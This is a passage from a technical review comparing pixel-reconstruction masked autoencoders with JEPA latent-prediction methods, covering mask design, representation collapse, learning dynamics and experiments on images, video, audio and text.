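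The penalty adds up the squared contribution of each patch. If the network estimates the grey of the hidden gravel from a single visible patch, hiding that patch would change the whole estimate, so the penalty is large. If ten patches each supply a tenth of the estimate, the penalty is a tenth as large. Masking therefore favours content that recurs in many patches, such as the dog or the shade of the ground. The masking ratio controls the strength of the penalty, and the patch size determines which pixels count as one contributor. At $m = 0$ the penalty disappears and the network is an ordinary autoencoder. Masking also changes nothing if pixels correlate only within their own patch.

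Interpolation is an easy way to reduce this loss. In a small experiment, Bisulco and colleagues arranged 32 values in a ring, each strongly correlated with its neighbours, and divided them into patches of eight. With half the patches masked, the linear encoder gave the most weight to the values at the edges of patches, because these are the most useful for predicting the patch next door. An ordinary autoencoder with the same number of features learned smooth waves instead.

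On CIFAR-10, raising either the masking ratio or the patch size made linear networks draw on more distant pixels. In MAEs built from ViTs, larger patches had the same effect, but the masking ratio mattered much less. The best masking ratio for linear-probing accuracy fell as the patches grew, and small patches with a high ratio gave the highest accuracy overall. Changing the patch size in these experiments also changed the size of the patches the ViT works with, which Kong and colleagues kept fixed, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The linear formula is also limited because it covers only correlations between pairs of pixels and its loss includes the visible patches.

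### Measuring what interpolation cannot recover

Neither theory gives a number we can compute for a mask before training. *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proposes one, which measures how much of the hidden content a method cannot recover if it assumes only that images are mostly smooth.

An image can be written as a sum of Haar wavelets, patterns of light and dark that each cover a square between 2 and 128 pixels wide. If a pattern's square lies entirely inside the hidden region, adding any amount of the pattern leaves the visible pixels unchanged, so they can't be used to determine how much of it the image contains. A method that assumes smoothness will set that amount to zero. A hole therefore hides a pattern only if the pattern's whole square fits inside it, regardless of the hole's total area or outline.

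Their score is

$$\nu = 0.24\,q_{32} + 0.30\,q_{64} + 0.46\,q_{128}$$

Here $q_s$ is the share of squares $s$ pixels wide that contain no visible patch, counting only squares that overlap a patch the network has to predict. The weights reflect how much of the detail in 512 photographs lies at each size. Patterns of 16 pixels or less fit inside one patch, so every mask hides them equally. The score excludes them, so the pebbles don't affect it.

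A network can predict some content that interpolation cannot recover. For example, interpolation cannot recover a dog's foreleg inside a 64-pixel hole, but a network that has learned how dogs are built can predict much of it. The score counts everything that requires such knowledge, along with coarse content that nothing in the image determines, and does not separate the two.

$\nu$ puts the ratio and the shape of a mask on one scale. Random masks have a $\nu$ of 0.015 when they hide 50% of the patches, 0.078 at 75% and 0.212 at 90%. Large blocks reach the same values with far fewer hidden patches. Horizontal strips one patch tall have a $\nu$ close to zero however long they are, because a 32-pixel square doesn't fit inside them. As a check, Xie and Alanwar filled in masked regions of 5,000 photographs with three algorithms that involve no learning. All three ranked the mask shapes in nearly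 the reverse order of $\nu$.

### Eight masks and two targets

Xie and Alanwar then trained a network with each of eight mask shapes. They used I-JEPA with a ViT-Small, an encoder smaller than ViT-Base, and made 300 passes through the 126,689 training images of ImageNet-100. With every mask shape, the encoder received 76 of the 196 patches, the network had to predict 92, and the remaining 28 were used for neither.

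They repeated the experiment with the same encoder, predictor and masks, but used normalised pixels as the target, with MAE's learning rate and weight decay. The table gives linear-probing accuracy averaged over two random seeds.

| Mask shape | $\nu$ | Pixel target (%) | I-JEPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strips one patch tall | 0.02 | 52.9 | 40.3 |
| Evenly dispersed patches | 0.02 | 53.1 | 42.0 |
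| Random patches | 0.03 | 55.1 | 40.8 |
| Twelve small blocks | 0.10 | 59.2 | 49.1 |
| Four blocks | 0.18 | 59.8 | 64.3 |
| Two blocks | 0.26 | 59.1 | 65.3 |
| Quadrants | 0.31 | 55.5 | 57.0 |
| One block | 0.35 | 58.3 | 62.9 |

Across the masks, accuracy varies by 6.8 points with pixel targets and by 25.1 points with I-JEPA. Pixel targets give 10 to 14 points higher accuracy than I-JEPA under the four masks with the lowest $\nu$, and 1.5 to 6.2 points lower accuracy under the other four.

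Latent prediction beats pixel prediction only when masks are large enough to prevent interpolation, like those I-JEPA was designed around, so predicting pixels does not seem wasteful in itself. When each target is used with its best mask, I-JEPA leads by 5.6 points. Training length may explain part of that lead, because I-JEPA does well after 300 passes through the data, whereas MAEs keep improving for well over a thousand.

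Xie and Alanwar also measured how much pixel detail the features retain, by training a linear model to recover a shrunken copy of each patch from its frozen features. The encoders trained on pixels scored between 23.7 and 25.1 decibels, and the I-JEPA encoders between 17.7 and 20.3, where a score 3 decibels higher means about half the squared error. So the pixel encoders kept more detail under every mask, as the objection predicts. Under random masks, however, they also classified images 14 points better than the I-JEPA encoders, so in that case the extra detail did not displace information about the categories.

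The large-block results fit the capacity argument better. Between the 100th and 300th pass, the pixel detail in the I-JEPA encoder with two blocks fell from 21.0 to 18.2 decibels, while its accuracy rose from 62.2% to 65.3%. The encoders with random or dispersed masks lost almost no detail over the same period and gained about two points of accuracy. Discarding detail may have helped the block encoders, but the strip masks also gave features with little pixel detail, at 18.9 decibels, and they had the lowest accuracy.

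In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, masking four blocks worked best for pixel reconstruction, beating random patches by 4.7 points, but in He and colleagues' test random patches beat blocks by 9.6 points. The difference is probably due to the masking ratio. Xie and Alanwar's encoder received 39% of each image and He and colleagues' only 25%, and when less of the image is visible, less of a large block can be predicted. A random mask at MAE's usual 75% ratio scored 58.5% in Xie and Alanwar's experiment, close to the best result for blocks.

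### A target that the encoder cannot change

Pixel prediction is less sensitive to the mask than I-JEPA is, which Xie and Alanwar attribute to the source of the targets. In I-JEPA, the encoder shapes its own targets, so if it represents only local texture, the targets contain only texture. Under a scattered mask, the predictor can then interpolate that texture from neighbouring patches, and the loss falls without the encoder representing the object. A pixel encoder can also learn to interpolate, but it cannot make its targets easier to predict.

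To test this explanation, they froze the trained target encoder from a run with four blocks and trained new encoders to predict its features. Before training, they wrote down that a gap of 8 points or less between random masks and blocks would support the explanation, and a gap of 15 or more would count against it.

| Target | Random patches (%) | Four blocks (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated during training | 42.1 | 61.2 | 19.1 |
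| Frozen | 67.3 | 68.8 | 1.5 |

With a frozen target, random masks gave the encoder an easier task than block masks did, with a final loss of 0.116 against 0.161, yet the features it learned were almost as good as those learned with blocks. This is strong evidence against the idea that masks work by making the task hard. The features depend largely on what the target contains.

Pixels are also a fixed target, but they contain every kind of content at once, which may be why accuracy with them still varied by 6.8 points. The frozen features left out much of the pixel detail. The comparison is uneven, though, because the frozen encoder had already trained for 300 passes, using block masks. Nobody has checked whether the gap returns when the frozen encoder comes from a run with random masks, which produces poorer features. Each frozen-target result comes from two runs, so there could still be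 a real gap of several points.

When a quarter of the images received random masks and the rest received four blocks, I-JEPA scored 52.8%, well below the 58.4% expected from a weighted average of the separate runs. Xie and Alanwar suggest that the easy images shift the shared target towards low-level content, so the model learns less from the hard images.

### Leaving enough to predict from

A high $\nu$ does not guarantee good features. Quadrants hide more coarse content than two or four blocks do, but they gave worse features with both targets. Xie and Alanwar therefore add a second condition, that enough hidden patches must have a visible patch among their eight neighbours. When they divided the same 92 hidden patches among different numbers of blocks, accuracy was 62.9% with one block and 65.3% with two. It stayed near 64% with three or four, then fell to 59.3% with six and 49.1% with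 twelve. One block leaves many hidden patches without a visible neighbour, while with twelve, interpolation can recover too much of the hidden content.

On images, the two conditions almost always change together. Across 22 mask configurations, the rank correlation between $\nu$ and the share of hidden patches with a visible neighbour was -0.995, so the experiments can't show which one limits accuracy. Xie and Alanwar also chose their thresholds for both conditions after seeing the results.

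A narrower test gives firmer evidence that the mask's layout matters. For each image they drew 16 placements of four blocks and kept the one with either the highest or the lowest $\nu$, so the number, size and style of the blocks stayed the same. The high-$\nu$ masks beat the low-$\nu$ masks in all five pairs of runs, by 6.5 points on average. Most of the difference came from the low-$\nu$ masks doing worse than a random draw, not from the high-$\nu$ masks doing better, so careful selection would add little to a mask that is already good.

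The two conditions are easier to tell apart in video. A small version of V-JEPA, the video counterpart of I-JEPA, was trained on UCF101, a collection of short clips of human actions. When the mask hid half of each clip, blocks that stayed in the same place through all the frames gave the best accuracy, 41.7%, against 38.1% for scattered pieces. When it hid 90%, scattered pieces did better, with 40.6% against 36.2% for the blocks. So much was missing at 90% that every mask prevented interpolation, and having something visible nearby helped. Removing whole frames was the worst mask at both ratios, because the network can copy the missing frame from the ones before and after it.

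V-JEPA's block masks scored 36.0% in this setting. Revealing 100 small pieces inside the hidden blocks raised the score to 48.7%, while hiding 100 extra pieces outside the blocks instead lowered it to 33.7%.

This account doesn't hold for sound. When Xie and Alanwar trained on spectrograms, which plot the strength of each pitch over time, $\nu$ had almost no relation to accuracy across eight masks. Random masks hid the smallest amount of coarse content but had the second-highest accuracy. Sounds often stay at the same pitches for a while, so copying along the time axis recovers about the same amount under every mask.

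All of these results come from one small encoder on one modest dataset for each kind of input, and most rest on two runs. The same image configuration scored up to 4 points differently on different models of graphics card. The cause was not traced, so image results were compared only between runs on the same model of card. The experiments show that the choice of mask can reverse a comparison between pixels and latents, but not where the reversal happens for a larger encoder.

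### Larger mask blocks in a large MAE

The best evidence for larger networks comes from *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, which compares ways of grouping masked patches when the target is pixels. Yang and colleagues trained a ViT-Huge on ImageNet-21K, masking either single patches or square groups of 2 by 2 or 4 by 4 patches. The table gives results at a 75% masking ratio for the original 8-block decoder and a deeper 32-block one.

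| Decoder depth | Group size | k-NN accuracy on ImageNet-1K (%) | ADE20K segmentation | NYUv2 depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 × 1 | 35.3 | 35.8 | 0.431 |
| 8 | 2 × 2 | 54.3 | 41.8 | 0.362 |
| 8 | 4 × 4 | 43.3 | 42.7 | 0.373 |
| 32 | 1 × 1 | 55.8 | 40.4 | 0.410 |
| 32 | 2 × 2 | 63.3 | 44.5 | 0.358 |
| 32 | 4 × 4 | 63.5 | 43.5 | 0.387 |

With the original decoder and the same pixel target, masking 2 by 2 groups of patches instead of single patches raised k-NN accuracy by 19 points and the segmentation score by 6. These gains are far larger than those Liu and colleagues got by smoothing the target or He and colleagues got by normalising it. Some of the apparent weakness of pixel targets therefore comes from masks that allow interpolation. With the deeper decoder, the k-NN gain shrinks to 7.5 points, so the benefits of the two changes partly overlap. The starting point of 35.3% is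 also unusually low.

Yang and colleagues give two reasons for the improvement. Larger groups prevent the network from copying neighbouring patches, and they leave the visible patches in larger connected pieces, each of which shows more of its surroundings. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

The best group size depends on the later task. Groups of 2 by 2 patches gave the lowest depth error, while 4 by 4 groups did better on segmentation with some decoders. Yang and colleagues chose 4 by 4 for their largest model. For 8 by 8 groups, they report only that the results were poor because the hidden regions became unpredictable. One such group covers a quarter of a 256-pixel image, so hiding 75% of the image this way leaves one visible piece about the size of a quadrant. Varying the group size or the masking ratio during training didn't help, and neither did multi-block masks like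 those of I-JEPA.

### Redrawing the mask at every pass

Medina Moreira and colleagues, whose theorem on noisy pixels assumed an average over all masks, also worked out what happens when training reuses a few fixed masks for each image instead of drawing new ones. In *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* they give each image $K$ fixed masks and calculate how many images per pixel a network needs before it starts to find the shared pattern. For a weak signal the number is approximately

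$$\left(1+\frac{c}{K}\right)\frac{\kappa_2}{\beta^2}, \qquad c=\frac{\rho^2+(1-\rho)^2}{2\rho(1-\rho)}$$

where $\beta$ is the signal strength, $\rho$ the masking ratio and $\kappa_2$ the average squared noise variance. At a ratio of 75%, a network with one fixed mask per image needs about 2.7 times as many images as one with unlimited masks. With ten masks it needs only 1.2 times as many. At 90%, one fixed mask raises the requirement 5.6 times. Each mask poses a different prediction problem about the same image, so new masks can partly replace new images.

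The theory also predicts that a linear network can favour the less noisy pixels from the moment it begins to find the pattern, but only if masks are redrawn rather than fixed for each image. Reusing masks therefore makes it harder for the network to ignore unpredictable detail.

Experiments on real images agree with the main prediction. In a small convolutional autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy generally rose with the number of masks per image and approached the accuracy reached with masks redrawn at every pass. A ViT-Base trained on ImageNet-100 also did better with redrawn masks than with fixed ones when training used no random cropping or flipping. With cropping and flipping, the gap narrowed substantially, mostly because the fixed masks did better. A new crop places different content under the same mask, so it also changes what the model has to predict. The results with cropping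 and flipping come from a single run for each setting.

Language models showed a similar pattern. Their average score over eight tasks was 62.7 with one mask per text, 65.8 with ten, and 66.4 with redrawn masks. Most of the benefit came from the first ten masks, as expected from the $1/K$ term.

At suitable masking ratios, the ViT-Base reached about the same accuracy with redrawn masks alone as with redrawn masks, cropping and flipping together. Cropping mattered more in He and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet-1K. Their ViT-Large, with redrawn masks, scored 73.5% under linear probing with random crops and flips and 65.7% without them. It was larger than the ViT-Base and trained for 800 passes instead of 100, which gave it more opportunity to memorise images that always appear in the same position.

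## Predicting representations instead of pixels

In latent prediction, the encoder shapes the targets it has to predict. Xie and Alanwar concluded that this makes I-JEPA much more sensitive to its mask than pixel prediction is. The same property could let latent prediction ignore unpredictable detail, such as the pebbles in gravel, but it also allows failures that can't happen with pixel targets.

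### One training step

Like an MAE, I-JEPA divides an image into 196 patches. It picks four target blocks, each covering 15 to 20% of the image, and one context block covering at least 85%. It then removes any context patches that also lie in a target block, so that the network cannot copy the answer from its input.

The context encoder, a ViT, turns the remaining context patches into features. The target encoder, a ViT of the same size, receives the whole image and outputs a vector for every patch, and the method keeps only the vectors at the target positions. Because the target encoder computes the vector for a foreleg patch from the whole image, that vector can describe the patch as part of a dog.

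The predictor is a narrower ViT. It receives the context features and a mask token for each patch of one target block, with a code for the patch's position, and it outputs a predicted vector for each of them. It runs once per block. With $M = 4$ blocks $B_1, \dots, B_M$, true target vectors $s_j$ and predictions $\hat{s}_j$, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j \in B_i}\lVert \hat{s}_j - s_j\rVert^2$$

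Training adjusts the predictor and the context encoder to lower this error. The program treats the target vectors as constants when it computes the gradient, a step called stopping the gradient. It then moves the target encoder's weights $\bar\theta$ a little way towards the context encoder's weights $\theta$:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\theta$$

A common starting value for $\tau$ is 0.996, so each step replaces 0.4% of the old weights and the targets change slowly.

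*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* reports that computing representation targets makes each I-JEPA training step about 7% slower than a pixel-reconstruction step, but that I-JEPA needs roughly a fifth as many steps.

### Why the targets can leave out the pebbles

The error of a latent predictor splits in the same way as a pixel error. If $h$ is the target vector for a hidden patch, $v$ the visible content and $g(v)$ the prediction, then

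$$E\lVert g(v) - h\rVert^2 = E\lVert g(v) - E[h \mid v]\rVert^2 + E\lVert h - E[h \mid v]\rVert^2$$

Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, use this decomposition to explain when latent prediction should work. With a pixel target, the last term depends only on the photographs, so no network can change it, but with a latent target it also depends on the target encoder. If the encoder gives the same vector to every arrangement of the pebbles, their arrangement adds nothing to the loss.

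In the three-pixel example, the pixel loss could not fall below 5, the variance of the noise. A target that keeps the useful and nuisance values and drops the noise allows a loss of 0. Dropping the brightness of the ground as well would not lower the loss, because that brightness is perfectly predictable.

Predicting representations helps less than this suggests, because the irreducible part of a pixel loss only adds noise to the gradients without changing their average.

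The loss also doesn't directly train the target encoder to drop the pebbles, since no gradient reaches that encoder. The detail has to disappear indirectly, as training strengthens the features in the context encoder that help prediction and slow averaging carries the change over to the targets.

To look for this effect, the I-JEPA paper trained a generative model to turn the predictor's output back into pictures. Pictures generated from the same prediction showed the same object parts in the same pose, such as the back of a bird, but differed in fine detail and background. The predictions therefore omit this varying information, though the encoder's features may retain some of it.

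### Collapse

If both encoders output the same vector for every patch of every image, the predictor can make the latent loss zero by always outputting that vector. An MAE has no such shortcut because its targets are the hidden pixels, which don't depend on the encoder.

A model with one number per patch shows how stopping the gradient helps. Let $x$ be a visible value and $y$ the hidden one, both with mean zero. The encoder multiplies its input by $w$, and the predictor multiplies the result by $v$. The prediction is $vwx$, the target is $wy$, and the loss is

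$$\tfrac12 E(vwx - wy)^2 = \tfrac12 w^2\,E(vx - y)^2$$

This is smallest at $w = 0$, the collapsed encoder. If the gradient also passed through the target, gradient descent would change $w$ at the rate $-w\,E(vx-y)^2$, which always shrinks it. With the target held constant, the rate is

$$wv\,(\lambda - v\sigma^2), \qquad \lambda = E[xy], \quad \sigma^2 = E[x^2]$$

When $w$ and $v$ start small and positive and $\lambda$ is positive, $w$ grows until $v$ reaches $\lambda/\sigma^2$, the best slope for predicting $y$ from $x$. The collapsed solution still has the lowest possible loss, but training moves away from it.

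So the protection comes from how training proceeds rather than from the objective, which makes it hard to guarantee for a deep network. Other common safeguards push the features of different images apart, as contrastive methods do, or force the features to vary and be uncorrelated. *LeJEPA* (2025), by Balestriero and LeCun, argues that each of these safeguards has at least two of four weaknesses: degenerate features can still satisfy it, the computation it needs grows with the square of the batch size or feature width, it is sensitive to settings and data, or it lacks a theoretical guarantee. Balestriero and LeCun were proposing a replacement, so they had a reason to stress these faults.

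### I-JEPA's test of the two targets

The 2023 I-JEPA paper compared a ViT-Large pretrained to predict a target encoder's output with one pretrained to predict pixels. It trained a linear classifier on each model's frozen features, using 1% of the ImageNet-1K labels, or 12 to 13 images per category. Accuracy was 66.9% after 500 pretraining passes when the model predicted the encoder's output, and 40.7% after 800 passes when it predicted pixels.

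The same paper also compares I-JEPA with the complete MAE recipe using 1% of the labels, and the gap is much smaller. A ViT-Large MAE reached 67.1%, against 69.4% for I-JEPA. In that comparison the researchers could fine-tune the encoder if that worked better than a linear classifier, which probably helped the MAE. The pixel version in the ablation also presumably kept masks and other settings chosen for latent targets. Unsuitable masks can greatly reduce accuracy, and training a ViT-Base I-JEPA with random masks lowered it from 54.2% to 17.6%. The 26-point gap in the ablation therefore mostly reflects how badly pixels fit into I-JEPA's design, and is a poor estimate of what an MAE loses by predicting them.

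I-JEPA's advantage varied across other tasks. With linear probes on ViT-Huge encoders, it reached 47.6% accuracy on the species photographs of iNaturalist 2018, compared with 32.9% for the MAE. The MAE was more accurate at counting objects in computer-generated scenes, at 90.5% compared with 86.7%, and the two tied at judging distance.

### Which features each objective learns first

Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, extended the one-number model to deep networks and compared the two objectives directly. Their encoder is a product of $L$ matrices, written $\bar W$, and a single matrix $V$ serves as decoder or predictor. With $\mathrm{SG}$ for the stopped gradient, the losses are

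$$L_{\text{MAE}} = \tfrac12 E\lVert V\bar W x - y\rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{JEPA}} = \tfrac12 E\lVert V\bar W x - \mathrm{SG}(\bar W)\,y\rVert^2$$

Each input coordinate is a separate feature. Its covariance $\lambda$ measures how strongly its visible and hidden values vary together. Its regression coefficient $\rho = \lambda/\sigma^2$ is the slope of the best line for predicting the hidden value from the visible one, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the visible value. Noise in the visible value that doesn't carry over to the hidden one leaves $\lambda$ unchanged but lowers $\rho$.

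Let $w$ be the strength with which the encoder passes on a feature. Littwin and colleagues prove that it changes during training as follows:

$$\text{MAE: } \dot w = \lambda\,w^{2-1/L} - \frac{\lambda}{\rho}\,w^3 \qquad\qquad \text{JEPA: } \dot w = \lambda\,w^{3-1/L} - \frac{\lambda}{\rho}\,w^3$$

The equations differ in one exponent. Setting the rates of change to zero shows that each feature settles at a strength of $\rho^{L/(L+1)}$ in the MAE and $\rho^L$ in the JEPA. With a five-layer encoder ($L = 5$), a noisy feature with $\rho = 0.25$ settles at about 0.31 in the MAE and 0.001 in the JEPA, while a feature with $\rho = 1$ settles at 1 in both. Latent prediction with a deep encoder therefore nearly erases noisy features, while pixel prediction only weakens them.

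The order of learning also differs. Starting from a small strength $\epsilon$, the time an MAE with more than one layer takes to learn a feature is approximately

$$t_{\text{MAE}} \approx \frac{L}{\lambda\,(L-1)\,\epsilon^{(L-1)/L}}$$

which depends on $\lambda$ but not on $\rho$. For the JEPA, the two largest terms are

$$t_{\text{JEPA}} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\frac{L}{(2L-1)\,\epsilon^{(2L-1)/L}} + \frac{L}{(2L-2)\,\rho\,\epsilon^{(2L-2)/L}}\right]$$

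A high $\rho$ shortens the second part. That part is about $\epsilon^{1/L}/\rho$ times the size of the first, so its influence grows with depth. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, $\epsilon^{1/L}$ is 0.03 for two layers and 0.25 for five.

Littwin and colleagues checked the predictions on Gaussian data with randomly initialised five-layer linear networks. When the features with higher covariance also had higher regression coefficients, the MAE and the JEPA learned them in the same order. When the features with higher covariance had lower coefficients, the MAE still learned them in that order, but the JEPA learned them in reverse. With limited training, the two could learn almost entirely different features.

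In the three-pixel example, however, the two patches share both the useful value and the ground's brightness exactly, so both features have $\rho = 1$. Their covariances are 1 and 4, respectively. Both equations scale with $\lambda$, so either objective learns the brightness four times as fast as the useful value. The preference that Littwin and colleagues found works against noisy features, so it doesn't favor the dog over equally predictable ground.

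The proofs assume a linear encoder, a one-layer decoder, very small and specially aligned starting weights, and features that are uncorrelated both within the visible patch and between the visible and hidden patches. The target comes from the current encoder instead of a slow average of its weights. Littwin and colleagues expect real data to depart considerably from the assumption about correlations, and they did not test nonlinear networks. Their result gives a plausible reason why latent prediction might favour clean features, but it doesn't establish that I-JEPA favours them for this reason.

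### Slow signals that nobody needs

The same analysis includes a model of video in which the network predicts the next frame. An image component has a regression coefficient near 1 if it persists from frame to frame and contains little noise. This can be true of objects, but also of a stain on the camera lens.

*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) had already demonstrated the danger. The researchers generated clips of a dot moving around a square and trained networks to predict later frames from the first frame and the dot's known movements. They then tested whether a linear layer could read the dot's position from the features. Some clips had background noise that either changed every frame or stayed fixed for the whole clip.

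With noise that changed in every frame, latent prediction worked well and needed no retuning as the noise became brighter. Pixel reconstruction also worked, but it needed retuning. With fixed noise, latent prediction failed, while reconstruction did well with noise up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

The latent methods used explicit safeguards against collapse instead of a slowly updated target encoder. One was VICReg, which requires features to vary between clips and to be uncorrelated with one another. An encoder can meet both requirements and make the next frame's features perfectly predictable by copying the background noise. The noise stays the same within a clip, so the features do too. It differs between clips, so the features vary, and its pixels are independent, so the features are uncorrelated. The total loss is then zero, although the features contain no information about the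 dot.

In another test, each clip showed three dots in separate colour channels. One followed the known movements, one moved unpredictably and one stood still. The table gives the error in reading each dot's position, as a fraction of the square's side length.

| Training | Dot with known movements | Unpredictable dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent prediction, VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
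| Latent prediction, contrastive | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Pixel reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Trained on the true positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

The latent methods located the stationary dot well and the dot with known movements badly. VICReg did worse on that moving dot than an untrained network, whose error was 0.235. Reconstruction captured both because its loss includes the pixels of every dot.

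This complicates the argument that latent prediction avoids wasting capacity, because the latent objectives concentrated more than the pixel objective did on a stationary background, which is nuisance detail. They coped most easily with unpredictable noise, but a squared pixel error doesn't reward predicting that noise on average either. The experiment used 28-by-28-pixel frames and small networks, and Sobal and colleagues say it is unclear whether the result holds for real video. They suggest that a model trained on dashboard footage might focus on the clouds instead of the traffic.

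### One prediction for many valid answers

LeCun (2022) noted in lecture slides that a system trained to make a single prediction learns the average of all plausible ones. For a latent predictor, this is $E[h \mid v]$, the average of the target vectors. This average describes the plausible contents well if their vectors lie close together, but may describe none of them if the vectors lie far apart.

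Latent prediction can reward text encoders for discarding meaning, and Dinh and Vo argue that this is why it has not become a standard way to train them. In "she poured the ___ into a cup", the missing word could be tea, coffee or milk. If the encoder gives these words distinct vectors, the predictor is left with an error it cannot remove. The encoder can lower the loss by merging the vectors, but this discards the differences in meaning between the words.

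To test this, they trained I-JEPA on 100,000 photographs and a text version on 100,000 sentences, for 15 passes each. The text model's validation loss jumped at step 9,340. At that point, the estimated variance of its targets given the context was 0.0116, about twice the image model's 0.0059. The effective rank of its features later fell from about 4.7 to 1.6 on validation data, and the target variance also fell, because the encoder was mapping every input to nearly the same representation.

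In a separate test after training on 3 million sentences, the text model's frozen features performed at chance, with 50.0% accuracy on a two-way sentiment task and 33.3% on a three-way task about whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, which predicts a probability for each possible word, scored 81.9% and 59.7%.

The collapse is clear, but its explanation is less certain. Dinh and Vo estimated the target variance for text from 16 alternative completions by a language model, and for images from altered copies of the true hidden region. Altered copies of one foreleg probably vary less than everything that could fill the gap, so the method favours the image model. They also chose a learning-rate schedule that made the collapse easy to observe. The image model's effective rank never exceeded about 4.9, although its features had 1,280 dimensions, so it was hardly well trained.

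Ambiguity also affects images, if less severely. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, give the predictor an extra input that can represent different possible contents. This input, $z$, is a random vector of 128 numbers. During training, one small network computes a distribution $q$ for $z$ from both the context features and the target features. Another computes a distribution $p$ from the context features alone. The loss is

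$$L = E_{z \sim q}\lVert s - g(c, z)\rVert^2 + \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where $c$ stands for the context features, $s$ for the target features and $g$ for the predictor. Because $z$ carries a hint about the target, the predictor no longer has to average over all the possibilities. The second term measures how far $q$ departs from $p$, and the weight $\beta$ sets the price of that departure. Without it, $z$ could simply carry the answer. After training, the program draws $z$ from $p$, and different draws give different predictions.

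Under matched conditions, linear-probing accuracy on ImageNet-1K rose from 72.9% to 73.5% for ViT-Base and from 77.5% to 78.3% for ViT-Large. ViT-Large also improved at counting objects, from 85.6% to 89.4%, but fell from 48.4% to 44.3% on iNaturalist 2018. Each of these figures comes from a single run. In pictures reconstructed from the predictions, different draws varied about four times as much over ambiguous regions as over sky or grass. The spread of the predictions correlated only weakly with their errors, with a rank correlation of 0.33 across all patches and 0.16 within a typical image.

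The small gains suggest that averaging does little harm to I-JEPA on ImageNet photographs. However, the method uses a single $z$ for the whole image, so it cannot easily represent separate uncertainties about several hidden blocks. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested only images, so it is unknown whether the same change would fix latent prediction on text.

### Learning from a pixel-trained teacher

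A network trained on pixels can supply fixed latent targets, which avoids the problem of the encoder changing its own targets. *Rethinking JEPA* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for video with a method called SALT. SALT first trains a teacher to reconstruct the pixels of hidden regions, using V-JEPA's large block masks. It then freezes the teacher and trains a new encoder, the student, with a predictor that estimates the teacher's features for the hidden regions. The second stage needs no slowly averaged copy of the student. Collapse to a constant output would give the student a high loss, because the teacher's features vary.

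Xie and Alanwar's frozen-target experiment on images used the same idea, but their frozen encoder was trained by latent prediction. In SALT, the student's targets all come from a network trained to reconstruct pixels.

Li and colleagues compared SALT with V-JEPA 2, which learns from a target encoder whose weights are a slow moving average. The table gives accuracy with frozen encoders on Something-Something-v2, which tests motion understanding, and Kinetics-400, which depends more on appearance.

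| Method | Encoder | Training videos | Something-Something-v2 (%) | Kinetics-400 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | ViT-Large | 22 million | 73.7 | 85.1 |
| V-JEPA 2 | ViT-Large | 3.6 million | 68.2 | 83.8 |
| SALT | ViT-Large | 3.6 million | 74.9 | 85.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | ViT-Huge | 22 million | 74.0 | 85.3 |
| V-JEPA 2 | ViT-Huge | 3.6 million | 73.4 | 84.6 |
| SALT | ViT-Huge | 3.6 million | 75.4 | 86.0 |

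SALT did better at both sizes, even against versions of V-JEPA 2 trained on far more videos. With the same data and the same total of 240,000 training steps (80,000 for SALT's teacher and 160,000 for its student), a ViT-Large trained with SALT led by 2.3 points on average over six benchmarks. Because SALT's target is fixed, the student's training loss also predicted its later accuracy, with an $R^2$ of 0.95. A JEPA's loss is a poor guide to the quality of its features because its targets keep changing.

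These results count against the strongest claim about pixel training, that it makes the encoder represent detail and leave out what recognition needs. The teacher's features had enough structure for a student to learn better features from them than V-JEPA 2 learned from its own targets.

The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that features trained on pixels work badly when used directly. In the tests with different teacher datasets, every student outperformed its teacher. In Li and colleagues' comparison of published models, VideoMAEv2, a billion-parameter network trained on pixels, scored only 56.1% on Something-Something-v2. Similarly, refining an image MAE after pre-training improved results a lot with frozen features but only a little after fine-tuning.

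SALT's scores are also weaker evidence for the quality of pixel features than they appear to be, because the student's accuracy hardly depended on the teacher's. Small teachers produced strong students. For example, a 2-billion-parameter student reached 76.1% on Something-Something-v2 with a 300-million-parameter teacher. If a mediocre teacher is good enough, much of the benefit must come from predicting fixed, learned features of hidden regions. A pixel loss can supply such features, but the experiments don't show how good they have to be, since Li and colleagues did not report results for a student trained on the features of an untrained network.

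## Which objective copes better with noisy data

Latent prediction should have a larger advantage over pixel reconstruction on noisy data than on clean photographs, because its target can leave out the noise. In many microscope pictures and ultrasound scans, much of the pixel variation comes from the instrument rather than the thing it records. Researchers have examined this idea with a linear theory, artificially corrupted photographs, and ultrasound scans of the heart and lungs.

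### Ranking directions by two scores

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares reconstruction with joint embedding, the family of methods that includes contrastive learning. A joint-embedding method makes two altered copies of an image, called views, and trains the network to give both views the same features. A constraint stops the network from giving every image the same features. Common alterations, called augmentations, include cropping the image and shifting its colours.

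All the networks in their model are linear. Clean images vary only along $k$ useful directions, and noise varies only along the others. The dataset contains noisy images $\tilde{x} = x + \gamma$, where $x$ is the clean image and $\gamma$ the noise. An augmentation turns a noisy image into the view

$$\tilde{x} + \theta + \alpha\gamma'$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the ordinary augmentations, and $\gamma'$ is fresh noise from the same distribution as $\gamma$. The alignment $\alpha$ measures how strongly the augmentations vary the same things as the noise. The reconstruction network must output $\tilde{x}$ from one view, while the joint-embedding network must produce matching features for two views. Both encoders have exactly $k$ features, just enough for the useful directions.

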